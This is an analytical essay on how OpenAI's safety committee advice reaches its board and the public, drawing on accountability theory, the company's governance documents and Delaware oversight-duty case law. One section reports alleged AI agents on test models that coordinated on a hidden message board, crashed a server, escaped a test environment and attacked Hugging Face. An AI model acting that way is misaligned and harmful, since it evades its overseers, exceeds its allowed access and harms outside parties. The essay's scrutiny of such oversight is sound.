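# Board Review and Public Disclosure of AI Safety Committee Recommendations

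## How safety advice reaches a board and the public

An AI safety committee is a standing body inside an AI company that reviews the safety of the company's models and either gives advice or makes decisions about it. Its members ask, for example, whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, whether its safeguards would hold, and whether the company should release it. Some committees are made up of employees who report to the chief executive, while others are made up of directors, the people who sit on the company's board. The full board has the highest legal authority in the company below its owners, and it can delegate a defined task to a smaller committee of directors, sometimes with the power to decide.

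OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has a committee at each level. The better known is the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which its board formed in May 2024. OpenAI announced that the SSC would report its first recommendations to the full board, and that after the board's review the company would tell the public which ones it had adopted. People disagree about whether a committee in that position has real influence, and about whether outsiders should see the advice itself. Both disputes concern accountability, which needs a definition first because companies and governments use the word so loosely.

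### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht University, defined accountability narrowly. He was writing about the European Union, and he complained that the concept had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions". He defined it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

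In an AI company, the actor might be a chief executive who has decided to release a model, and the forum a committee of directors. The chief executive has to present the test results and the reasons for thinking the model safe enough. The directors can question the weak points and conclude that the case fails. Bovens would call this accountability only if the chief executive could face consequences, even if the directors never impose them. Otherwise, the chief executive is merely handing over information. A veto counts as a consequence because the forum can block or amend the decision, and bad publicity can count too.

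He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because of institutions like the ombudsman, an official who investigates complaints against public agencies. In many countries an ombudsman has no formal power to punish anyone but still gets results. The ombudsman exposes a failure and suggests a remedy, parliament presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. A safety committee that can only advise might work the same way, provided somebody with power learns what it advised.

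Bovens also argued that openness alone is not enough for accountability, because a company or government can release information that no particular forum examines. He distinguished accountability, which looks back at what a decision-maker did, from consultation, in which people shape a decision by contributing views beforehand, though he conceded that the line is thin in practice. By that standard, a committee that writes advice before a launch begins to hold the company's leaders to account only when they must justify to it what they did with the advice and it can act on their answer.

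### Kinds of body and kinds of power

Safety advice can come from a management group, a board committee or an outside advisory board. A management group consists of employees, who know the models well but depend for their jobs on the executives they advise. Directors on a board committee are more independent because they supervise the chief executive, but they learn about the technology mostly through briefings. Members of an outside advisory board hold no post at the company, so they can speak freely, though only about what the company chooses to show them.

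OpenAI's management group is the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The company created it under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, which set policy for models that could cause severe harm. At the time, OpenAI described the group as a source of expertise for both its leadership and its directors. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets out the procedure in more detail.

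Before a release, staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report, which the SAG uses to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI defines two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and "Critical" if it creates an unprecedented route to such harm. The company defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. Staff describe the safeguards in a second report. The SAG can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release.

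The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the SAG's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who settles the group's position when it needs a final decision. Leadership can decide without the SAG's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster" by delaying.

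The SAG can only advise. An approval right is much stronger, because the company cannot act until the holder consents. A committee with only a power to halt must step in to stop a release, which goes ahead if the committee stays silent. That power is therefore of little use to a committee that hears of a launch late or learns little about it.

### The committee of May 2024

OpenAI's board formed the SSC on 28 May 2024. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the company had dissolved its Superalignment team less than ten days earlier. The team worked on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had both left, and Leike had publicly accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products".

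OpenAI (2024) gave the committee 90 days to evaluate and develop the company's processes and safeguards. The committee would then share its recommendations with the full board. After the board's review, the company would publish an update on the recommendations it had adopted, "in a manner that is consistent with safety and security". These terms, set before the committee started work, meant that the public would learn only about adopted recommendations, and only as much about those as the company considered safe to disclose. OpenAI set no deadline for the board's review or the public update.

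Four directors led the committee: Bret Taylor, who chaired the full board; Adam D'Angelo, Quora's chief executive; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five employees were also members: Aleksander Madry (head of preparedness), Lilian Weng (safety systems), John Schulman (alignment science), Matt Knight (security) and Jakub Pachocki (chief scientist). Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined the committee in June when he became a director. OpenAI also planned to consult outside experts who were not members, including the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin.

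Six of the committee's nine original members worked for OpenAI, and several of them ran the processes under review. There is a practical case for including them, since nobody outside the company knew those processes as well. Altman's position was harder to defend because he ran the company, helped lead the assessment of its safeguards, and sat on the board that received the result. OpenAI did not explain whether the other five employees had votes.

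### The update of September 2024

The 90 days ended on 26 August. On 16 September, OpenAI published *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), which grouped the committee's recommendations into five areas.

| Area | Firmest commitment | What an outsider could check later |
|---|---|---|
| Independent governance | The SSC becomes an oversight committee of the board, with a named chair, briefings on major releases and authority to delay a release | The membership, though not the briefings |
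| Security | OpenAI is "pursuing" tighter internal separation of information and more round-the-clock security staff, and is evaluating an industry centre for sharing threat intelligence | Very little, with no numbers, standard or date |
| Transparency | OpenAI will "look for more ways" to explain its safety work | Almost nothing, since the examples are reports it had already published |
| Outside collaboration | OpenAI will "explore more opportunities" for independent testing | Projects already under way, such as agreements with the US and UK AI Safety Institutes |
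| A single safety framework | OpenAI will establish an integrated framework with defined success criteria for launches, subject to the SSC's approval | Whether the framework appears, and who approves it |

The commitment on governance is by far the most specific. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and the other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman. Altman, Taylor and the five employees no longer belonged to the committee, although OpenAI listed the new committee's members without mentioning the departures. According to OpenAI, a committee with a majority of insiders had recommended independent oversight. This is the best sign in the update that the advice had some effect, but outsiders cannot tell whether the idea came from the committee or from the other directors.

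In September 2024 OpenAI promised a single, integrated framework and wrote that the SSC would approve it. Under the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, proposed changes follow the usual process, in which the SAG recommends and leadership decides, and the rule on updates does not mention the SSC. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European law, staff present material updates to the SSC "for oversight", which is weaker than approval. The published wording leaves open whether OpenAI regards the integrated framework of 2024 as something different from either document, or whether the SSC approved both without a rule that required it to.

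The omissions are more serious than the vagueness. OpenAI did not publish the text of any recommendation, so readers cannot check the company's description against the original. It also did not say whether the board declined or weakened any recommendations. The phrase "recommendations across five key areas, which we are adopting" could mean that the board accepted everything, or that the company was sharing only the part it had accepted. OpenAI could have published the same update if the committee had made five recommendations and the board had accepted them all, or if the committee had made twenty and the board had accepted only the mildest five.

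The update also contains no deadlines, so nobody can say that OpenAI is late in exploring opportunities for independent testing or in evaluating an information-sharing centre. The company did not promise to report back on the five areas either, so outsiders have no set occasion to ask what came of them.

### Ways of publishing advice

In 2024, OpenAI chose to publish only the recommendations it adopted, so the public does not learn about the advice it did not adopt. A company can disclose less by keeping the whole process internal, or it can be considerably more open.

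At the next level of disclosure, a company publishes a report but keeps the right to redact it first. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for deploying a major model, but it may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. Its employees may request a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information. The list of public disclosures does not include that recommendation, so readers outside the company have no assurance of learning when leadership overrode the group.

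A right to redact can come with terms that limit the company as well as the author. In November 2026 OpenAI announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that it would admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company for a time with access to some internal material. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), quoted one of them, Apollo Research, on its terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing and roughly how much it mattered, which is more than they could learn from the September 2024 update.

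Under the most demanding arrangement, the committee's full recommendations are published, and the recipient must answer each one publicly by a deadline. The recipient can still refuse, but everyone can see the refusal and the reason for it. This arrangement is the closest to the ombudsman in Bovens' account, whose influence depends on others being able to act on the ombudsman's findings. OpenAI made no such commitment in either of its 2024 announcements.

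### From advice to the power to delay

The SSC began as an adviser. The directors of OpenAI's nonprofit expanded its powers on 15 September 2024 by unanimous written consent, a resolution that directors pass by signing it instead of meeting. The next day, OpenAI announced that the SSC would, "along with the full board", oversee model launches, with the authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns.

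The phrase "along with the full board" leaves unclear whether the committee can delay a model by itself or needs the other directors to agree. OpenAI's later descriptions do not match each other. *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, attributes the authority to delay to the SSC without mentioning the full board. The Preparedness Framework, published two months later, gives the SSC visibility into OpenAI's processes and a right to review decisions and demand reports, but it gives the power to reverse a decision or order a different course to "the Board".

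The difference matters only when the committee and the other directors disagree, for example if the four members of the SSC wanted to stop a launch and a majority of the full board, including the chief executive, wanted to proceed. Nothing OpenAI had published by the spring of 2025 made clear whose decision would stand.

### The memorandum of October 2025

OpenAI's negotiations with two state governments produced a firmer statement of the SSC's powers. The company wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also weigh a stated public purpose. The nonprofit above it, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would keep control by appointing and removing the new corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could review the plan because the nonprofit holds charitable assets. In the California Attorney General's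 *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), agreed on 27 October, OpenAI made representations about its future structure, and the attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to object.

Under paragraph 8, the business's directors may consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, not the financial interests of shareholders. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. This rule goes beyond the usual duty in a public benefit corporation, where directors balance the public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. But a rule about directors' reasons is hard to enforce, because a director who favours a release can sincerely argue that getting the model to the public serves humanity.

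Under paragraph 9, the SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, not the business. This protects it from the business's shareholders but raises a legal difficulty, since a committee of one corporation does not automatically have authority inside another. OpenAI therefore agreed that the nonprofit and the business would sign a contract giving the SSC "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, consistent with the practice before the restructuring. "Effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, or that the arrangement amounts to an approval right without quite being one. The contract would presumably specify which meaning applies.

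Under paragraph 10, the chair must be a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the business. Kolter, who kept the post, can attend every meeting of the business's board and its committees as an observer. He receives all the information that its directors regularly get, plus any further safety information that reaches them. A chair with no seat on the business's board owes it no loyalty, and the right to observe reduces the risk that he learns of a launch too late. Only the chair is barred from the business's board. Other members of the SSC may sit on both boards, and so may review plans that they have already heard, and perhaps supported, as directors of the business.

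Paragraph 11 describes the SSC's strongest power. The committee can require measures to reduce risk, up to halting a model's release, even where the applicable risk thresholds would allow the release. For example, if the SAG finds that a model falls below High in every category and leadership approves the launch, the SSC could still stop it because of a concern that no threshold captures. OpenAI represented that the committee already had this authority. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the SSC's authority, but the paragraph does not expressly give him the right to block one.

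The only stopping power that paragraph 11 spells out is halting a release, but some dangers arise before release. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that in July 2026, AI agents running on experimental versions of OpenAI's models reached the internet from a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. Those models were still being tested, so a veto over releases would not by itself have stopped the attack. The SSC's remit also covers model development, and "mitigation measures" could well include restrictions on testing, but the memorandum does not confirm this. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that an OpenAI spokesman responded that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company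 over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

Under paragraph 14, at least one "current" director of the nonprofit, besides the SSC's chair, would serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) contains parallel terms, which call for at least two directors who serve only on that board, including the chair. About seven weeks before the year was up, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, announced in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the SSC. He also attends the business's board as a non-voting observer, according to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* (2026). His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's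 terms, but it satisfies California's paragraph 14 only if "current" means a director at the time of the deadline, and not someone who already sat on the board in October 2025.

### Documents outside public view

The memorandum makes the attorney general's office a new forum, in Bovens' sense, for holding OpenAI accountable. Its staff can question senior managers every quarter and members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee twice a year, and either side can take a dispute to court in San Francisco. The public is in a weaker position because the California Attorney General published the memorandum without the two documents that define the SSC's powers most precisely.

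The memorandum includes only one clause of the written consent of 15 September 2024, on "overseeing and reviewing" safety and security processes. That clause describes supervision. It doesn't show whether the consent also contains a power to stop a launch, or how many members must vote for it. The details of the approval right belong in the contract between the nonprofit and the business: which actions need approval, how much notice the committee gets, and what happens if the business goes ahead without it. OpenAI must promptly send the contract and any material amendment to the attorney general. No paragraph of the memorandum requires OpenAI to publish the consent, the contract, or the SSC's 2024 recommendations.

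Paragraph 17 commits the business to issuing, at least once a year, a fully public report that demonstrates progress toward its mission. OpenAI could meet this commitment without disclosing anything the SSC had advised, required or stopped.

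## The case for sending safety advice through the board

The case for sending a safety committee's advice to the full board is that directors can act on it and have something to lose by ignoring it, which makes secrecy matter less. Directors can give the chief executive orders, which outside experts and journalists cannot do. Once they receive a warning in writing, ignoring it can expose them to a lawsuit.

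### Who can give orders

OpenAI's business is incorporated in Delaware, where the law puts directors in charge of a company. Directors usually leave daily decisions to executives but can overrule or dismiss them. The Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears the state's corporate disputes, upheld that power in 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *DSM Holdco, Inc. v. Demoulas*. The court found that three directors had acted in good faith when they suspended and later dismissed a chief executive who ran the business well but had long resisted the board's oversight.

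A committee of employees has no comparable power. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) write in *How to design an AI ethics board* that it is "very difficult, if not impossible" to make an internal body's decisions legally binding. Management can also disband such a group, so its members depend on good relations with executives or directors. A company can agree by contract to follow an outside body's decisions, but it can still break the contract, and the worst legal consequence is liability for the breach.

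Schuett and colleagues think an ethics board could reduce risk more easily if it could communicate directly with the directors, ideally through a risk committee. The directors would also need enough expertise to understand a warning and would need to care about it more than about profit or prestige. A committee of directors is in a stronger position if the full board has delegated some authority to it, though OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, as a committee of the nonprofit, still relies on a contract to bind the business.

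Boards with the legal authority to act can still fail to enforce their decisions. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman. He soon returned, and some of those directors had to resign after criticism inside the company and a public outcry (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*). In 2016, the directors of Blue Bell, a Texas ice cream maker, voted to stop the chief executive from also chairing the board, but reversed the vote after he threatened to resign. In both cases the chief executive had leverage of his own, and advisers with no authority at all would have been in an even weaker position than the directors.

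### The oversight duty

Directors who receive good advice may prefer to ignore it. Delaware's oversight duty is meant to make that harder by requiring directors to set up a system for monitoring the company's central risks and to respond to its warnings. The courts developed the duty mostly through derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

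The duty is usually named after *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders blamed the directors for failing to prevent the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen thought the claim weak and approved a modest settlement, but he wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that important information reaches them in time. An "utter failure to attempt to assure a reasonable information and reporting system exists" would breach their duty. He also called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

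*Stone v. Ritter* (2006) concerned AmSouth, a bank that paid $50 million in fines and penalties after employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected the suit against the directors because they had a reporting system, and its failure to catch the problem did not prove that they had acted in bad faith. The court confirmed that directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system, or if they have one and consciously fail to monitor it.

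It also classed such failures as breaches of the duty of loyalty. This matters in practice because Delaware lets a company exempt its directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty.

For years after that, plaintiffs rarely got far, until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019). The Delaware Supreme Court case concerned a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell that killed three people and led the company to recall all its products. According to the complaint, regulators had found problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and the company had five positive tests for listeria in 2013 and ten in 2014. Managers knew, but the minutes of the board's 2014 meetings contain no discussion of listeria. The only reference to food safety that year was an executive's report in September that an outside audit "went well". The board still did not discuss listeria when it met on 19 February 2015,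 shortly after Texas officials had reported it in the company's products and four days before the first recall.

The lower court had dismissed the case. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and regular management reports on its operations, so the judge thought the shareholder was really complaining that a monitoring system had worked badly. Strine disagreed, because none of this gave the board its own system for monitoring food safety. The directors had no food safety committee, set aside no regular time for the subject and did not require managers to bring them safety reports, even though food safety was central to a company that made only ice cream. The court's basic requirement was that directors try to set up a board-level system. Morris James' *Delaware Supreme Court Revives Fiduciary Duty Claims in Derivative Lawsuit* describes the bar for such claims as high but not insurmountable.

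Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) argued that the ruling applied the existing duty and was no "sea change". That seems right as a matter of doctrine, but after the ruling directors could no longer defend themselves by pointing to a company's compliance with regulations and saying that safety was management's job.

In the Boeing case, shareholders alleged both kinds of failure. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019. According to The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021), Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Boeing's board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the first crash and the second.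 Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* notes that she let the oversight claims against the directors proceed but dismissed the claims against the officers.

The case then settled for $237.5 million, which JD Supra, a legal news service, called "staggering". Directors' insurance commonly covers such payments, so the sum is better evidence of the claim's strength than of what individual directors stood to lose. Even so, *Boeing* (2021), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, grouped the ruling with others in which independent directors, who do not work for the company, faced possible personal liability after a safety disaster.

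Blue Bell's directors had no system for hearing about danger, and Boeing's were accused of lacking one and of ignoring warnings. An AI company's directors therefore take one legal risk if they avoid hearing about safety and another if they ignore a warning. Those risks are the best legal argument for sending them safety advice. The argument also applies to officers, because the Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that they have oversight duties. But officers answer to the board, and a warning that stops with them may never reach anyone who can overrule them.

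### A second source of information

The courts require directors to make a good-faith effort to create a reporting system but let them design it. Schuett proposes one part of it, an internal audit function, by which he means a team that checks whether the company's risk management works and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Directors who work part-time depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. If a chief risk officer reported that a model's risks were under control, the head of internal audit would tell the directors how far to trust that report, and might warn them that the method behind it was flawed.

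At an AI company, the auditors could ask why staff tested for some dangerous capabilities and not others. They could attend the meetings where staff interpret the results, since people who want to launch a model may play down worrying findings. They could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework, because the expense of a pause gives everyone involved a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Employees who feared retaliation from a manager could bring their concerns to the auditors.

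This would help with the problem at Blue Bell, where the directors heard about the favorable audit but not about the positive tests. It might also have mattered at OpenAI in 2023, when directors reportedly felt that Altman had withheld information from them. Schuett is cautious about the OpenAI case because many details were not public and nobody can say what internal audit would have changed.

He also acknowledges that few people know both AI and auditing, and that audits can delay launches by weeks or months. When he wrote, none of the leading AI developers seemed to have an internal audit function. He proposes adding outside auditors and testers because, he acknowledges, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are formally independent. Schuett and colleagues similarly advise ethics boards to compare several sources, because a company can withhold information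 or bury the important part in a long document.

### A warning in the minutes

Suppose a Delaware AI company has nine directors, three of whom form its safety committee. Tests show that a new model's safeguards against helping with biological weapons fail in long conversations. The committee advises a two-month delay to fix them. The minutes record the advice, and the other six directors, including the chief executive, vote to release the model on schedule. Someone uses it in an attack, and the company loses customers and pays large fines. A shareholder who wanted to recover the company's losses from the six directors would have to do the following:

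1. Win the right to sue for the company. That decision normally belongs to the board, so the shareholder must either ask it to sue or give specific reasons to doubt that a majority could decide impartially. Here that means five of the nine. In *Marchand*, the lower court dismissed the claim against Blue Bell's executives because the shareholder had cast doubt on directors with seven of the 15 votes, and needed eight.
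2. Identify a breach. The shareholder could not plausibly say that the board had no reporting system, because the committee existed and delivered its warning. The claim would have to be that the directors consciously ignored it.
3. Prove bad faith. The minutes show that the six directors knew about the danger, but a director can know about a danger and honestly decide that it is worth accepting.
4. Prove that the breach caused the company's losses. The directors would argue that the attacker could have used another model, or that two months would not have been enough to fix the safeguards.

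The third step would probably decide the case. If the minutes showed a two-hour discussion in which directors questioned the testers, heard evidence that the failure was rare, and ordered extra monitoring after release, the six would very likely win, even if their decision proved disastrous. Under the business judgement rule, courts generally do not second-guess a decision that informed and independent directors make in good faith.

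The claim would be much stronger if the minutes showed that the directors spent five minutes on the subject, asked nothing about the failed safeguards, and gave no reason for going ahead except a rival's launch date, and if the company's lawyers had told them that the release would break a legal requirement. The lawyers' advice would matter most, because Delaware gives directors wide freedom to take business risks but does not let them knowingly break the law for profit.

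The committee's warning appears in both versions but does not decide the outcome in either. Because of the warning, the directors cannot claim they did not know, so their defence depends on what they did next. Directors who understand this have a reason to question the testers and write down why they disagreed with the committee.

### What shareholders can inspect

Shareholders can obtain board minutes under Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law, which lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The shareholder in *Marchand* built his case this way, as Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors* explains. Blue Bell handed over its minutes, and the complaint centered on the absence of any mention of listeria in them.

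Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025. The old law did not define "books and records", and courts had sometimes ordered companies to produce directors' emails. The amended law lists what counts, including the minutes of the board and its committees, records of their actions, and materials they received in connection with those actions. A shareholder must describe the purpose and the records sought "with reasonable particularity", and the records must relate specifically to the purpose. Getting anything beyond the list is much harder, although a court can order the functional equivalent of minutes if the company has none.

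The change protects companies from broad searches, but it also makes the board route more important. Shareholders at this stage will now usually be unable to get a warning that an employee emailed to a manager, but a committee's minutes are on the list of records they can inspect. The list also covers materials connected with "actions taken", so a company could argue that it excludes a briefing the directors received but did not act on. The minutes of that meeting would still be open to inspection.

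OpenAI's structure also makes the SSC's advice harder for investors to inspect, because the committee's minutes belong to the nonprofit, which has no shareholders. Investors in the business can ask for the records of its own board and committees, so they would probably see the SSC's advice only if it had reached the business's directors. Even then, the company can usually require them to keep the records confidential, so inspection doesn't replace publication.

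### How much the threat is worth

The most serious objection is that directors rarely lose these cases. In 2023, the Court of Chancery dismissed a suit over the purchase of TIDAL, a music streaming service, by Block, the payments company led by Jack Dorsey. A committee of Block's directors had approved the $306 million deal after learning that TIDAL was failing financially, was losing major contracts and was under criminal investigation, and that Dorsey was the only member of management who supported the purchase. In the opinion, which Justia reproduces, the court called the deal "by all accounts, a terrible business decision" but said that independent directors are free to make such a decision in good faith.

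If directors can buy TIDAL on those facts, they can probably release a model against a committee's advice. One reply is that the threat of liability affects directors long before a final judgement. *Marchand* and *Boeing* were both rulings on whether a suit could go ahead, and Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million without a trial. Most directors would also rather not explain under oath why they overruled a warning about mass deaths. However, the threat gives them a strong reason to consider the advice seriously and a much weaker reason to follow it.

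AI companies may also have an easier defence than Blue Bell or Boeing did. Both companies worked under detailed safety rules, and the oversight duty is strongest where a company may be breaking the law. In a 2009 case about Citigroup, the Court of Chancery refused to hold directors liable for missing the warning signs of losses on subprime mortgages, because it saw those losses as an ordinary business risk. Directors of an AI company could describe a risky launch in the same way if no law required the missing safeguard. The argument gets weaker as governments turn safety frameworks into legal obligations. A court might also decide that mass casualties are not an ordinary business risk, but that is uncertain.

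Another objection is that directors owe the duty to the company and its shareholders, while the victims of an AI disaster may have no connection to either. This made little difference to the directors' incentives at Blue Bell, since customers stopped buying ice cream and the company nearly ran out of money. But an AI company might cause harm that nobody can trace to it, or more harm than it could pay for, and the oversight duty does little to prevent losses that the company doesn't bear.

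OpenAI's agreement with California partly answers this, because its mission-only rule excludes protecting revenue as a reason for a director to vote for a risky launch. If a director voted for that reason and the minutes recorded it, that could help to show bad faith, though few directors would state it openly. The attorney general can also go to court over the agreement without owning shares.

The last objection is that if a written warning can later become evidence, a company's lawyers may advise people to soften it or deliver it by phone. Lawyers who advise boards generally recommend the opposite. Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) concluded from *Marchand* that boards should document their deliberations and responses well enough to show that they met their duty. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) likewise stresses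 the need for records that a company can produce when shareholders ask to inspect them. Blue Bell's directors gained nothing from minutes that omitted the subject, because the court inferred that nobody had raised it.

That answer is convincing for directors who intend to act on a warning, since the record protects them, but less so for those who expect to reject one, because an overruled warning would be very damaging evidence in a lawsuit. Safety committee members, by contrast, have good reason to insist that the company record their advice in full, because if the launch goes badly, the minutes are their best evidence that they objected.

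## The case that board review filters safety advice

A warning puts pressure on directors only if it reaches the minutes. Critics of OpenAI's arrangement argue that safety advice is much weaker by the time it gets there, and that the public then sees only what the full board chooses to publish. Management controls what the committee learns, and the committee's part-time members have no staff of their own to find out more. Most of them also sit on the board of the business they supervise.

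### What management tells the committee

OpenAI's employees judge which incidents are serious enough to take to directors, and the SSC can't give advice about a problem it hasn't heard of. The SSC can demand a report, but its members have to suspect a problem before they know which report to demand.

The weeks before the attack on Hugging Face show how much can happen below the committee's level. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of legal advocates and former employees that has campaigned over OpenAI's restructuring, reconstructed the events from the company's disclosures and press reports. OpenAI's agents had been exchanging messages on an improvised board since 12 May, and a team noticed this but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server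 on 4 July. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing on 7 July, and the attack followed within days.

Somebody could have told the SSC at several points in those weeks, but the coalition could not establish whether anybody did. OpenAI has said that the SSC is overseeing the investigation, so the committee eventually learned of the problem, but by then it could only help prevent the next one. The members may have known earlier and agreed with the staff, which would be a different and arguably worse failure.

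Employees can sometimes go around their managers. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), they alleged that the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and warned that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They addressed an open letter to the board and the SSC, among others. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI replied that the three had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

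Outsiders can't tell which account is right, but the warning about colleagues doesn't depend entirely on that. An employee who merely suspects that the researchers are telling the truth has a reason to be careful when talking to a director.

### November 2023

Critics' best example of a board that could not rely on its information is OpenAI's own board before the SSC existed. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and later joined the SSC.

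In May 2024, Toner, who now directs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, said on the podcast *The TED AI Show* that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not know how well those processes worked. Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026) reports that in November 2026 she said she would of course vote the same way again, and that people are in trouble if their hopes for the future depend on one person being trustworthy.

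Other insiders gave similar evidence in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In video testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, McCauley said, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He worked at the company every day, so directors who visit a few times a year would presumably take longer than he did.

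This evidence came out in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns a competing AI company. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026), his lawyers used the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, and OpenAI says the competition is the real reason he sued.

OpenAI gives a different account. In March 2024 it announced that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust between Altman and the directors and did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. The firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. After Toner's interview, Bret Taylor, the chair of the new board, said that the company was disappointed that she kept returning to these issues. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings, so readers could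 not see the evidence behind them.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Toner complains that directors could not trust the chief executive's reports, including those about safety, and WilmerHale agreed that trust had broken down. She doesn't claim that a particular dangerous product caused the dismissal. A board that can't trust its chief executive's reports can't review safety advice properly, whoever is to blame.

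The episode also shows what directors risk when they use their powers. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for advanced AI, testified at the trial that the replacements lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the directors who left. An SSC member who wants to stop an important launch would remember that the employees sided with Altman in 2023. The comparison isn't exact. Halting one model threatens people's jobs and shares much less than dismissing a popular chief executive, and OpenAI has changed its structure since.

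### Directors without a staff

A committee that doubts what management tells it needs someone to check it. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called it unrealistic to expect part-time directors alone to oversee a company with thousands of employees, and asked OpenAI to give the SSC full-time staff and money for consultants. Ten months later, the coalition found no public evidence that the nonprofit had assigned anyone to oversee the business. The nonprofit had announced its first full-time hires only in March 2026, for grantmaking and general operations, and still had no chief executive.

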